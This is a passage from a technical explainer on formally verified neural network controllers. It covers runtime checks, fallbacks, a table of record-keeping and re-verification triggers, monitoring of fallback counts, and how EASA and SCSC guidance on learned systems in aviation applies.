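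The plot would be more informative if the developer marked each command by whether its input passed the exact membership test, rather than colouring it by distance from a repair sample. The same recording would then give the coverage of the certificate and show when a fallback would have taken over.

### What to record, and when to verify again

A runtime check makes the certificate part of the running system, so its record needs more than the network, region, constraint and verifier settings.

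| Entry | What it should contain | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The exact file, a checksum and the scaling of the inputs | Any change to the weights or scaling, including conversion to lower precision |
| Constraint | The formula, with units | A stricter or different limit |
| Regions | All centres, the ε for each input and any extra conditions | A need to cover new inputs |
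| Verifier | Name, version, settings and any independent check of the proof | Discovery of a bug that could affect the verdict |
| Arithmetic | The precision used by the verifier and the device, and the margin for rounding | A new processor or numerical library |
| Coverage | The share of new inputs inside the regions, and how, when and from whom they came | A new wearer, surface or sensor |
| Check and fallback | The version of each, and the proof that the fallback meets the constraint | Any change to either |

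Loosening a limit does not require a new proof, since an output of at most 3 is also at most 4. A new wearer does not invalidate the proof either, but fewer inputs may fall inside the certified neighbourhoods. The device can detect this by logging how often the fallback acts. If tests had found that at most 0.15% of inputs were uncovered, the developer would expect at most about 90 fallback decisions in ten minutes. A count of 600 would be a clear reason to record new inputs and verify neighbourhoods around them.

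### What the European aviation regulator asks for

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for evidence that a learned system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". This includes verification, robustness testing, performance monitoring and configuration control (tracking exactly which version is in use). EASA suggests that authorities also ask what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and how the operator will detect changes in the data after deployment.

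A local certificate with a complete record answers some of these questions well. It specifies the network version and the exact input limits, and the log of fallbacks is a form of operational monitoring. But it proves the constraint only within its neighbourhoods, and the declared domain will usually be much larger. An applicant would need the runtime check and a safe fallback for the rest of the domain.

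Operational domains are also hard to translate into neighbourhoods, because a domain describes conditions such as weather, speed or type of airspace, whereas a neighbourhood is a set of numerical inputs to a network. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on this translation. The coverage tests are the natural way to link the two, provided that the developer records inputs under all the conditions in the declared domain.

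The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) has a related objective that "operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated". A fallback is one way to meet this objective.

EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Most neural network verifiers are not AI-based, but by the same reasoning it would be better to choose one that produces proofs a separate program can check.

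Most of this guidance is still in draft. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal prepares the industry for systems that assist people or work in a team with them, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. A policy that controls an aircraft without a person present belongs to a higher level of automation. EASA covers that level and reinforcement learning in the draft third issue of its concept paper on AI, on which it accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).
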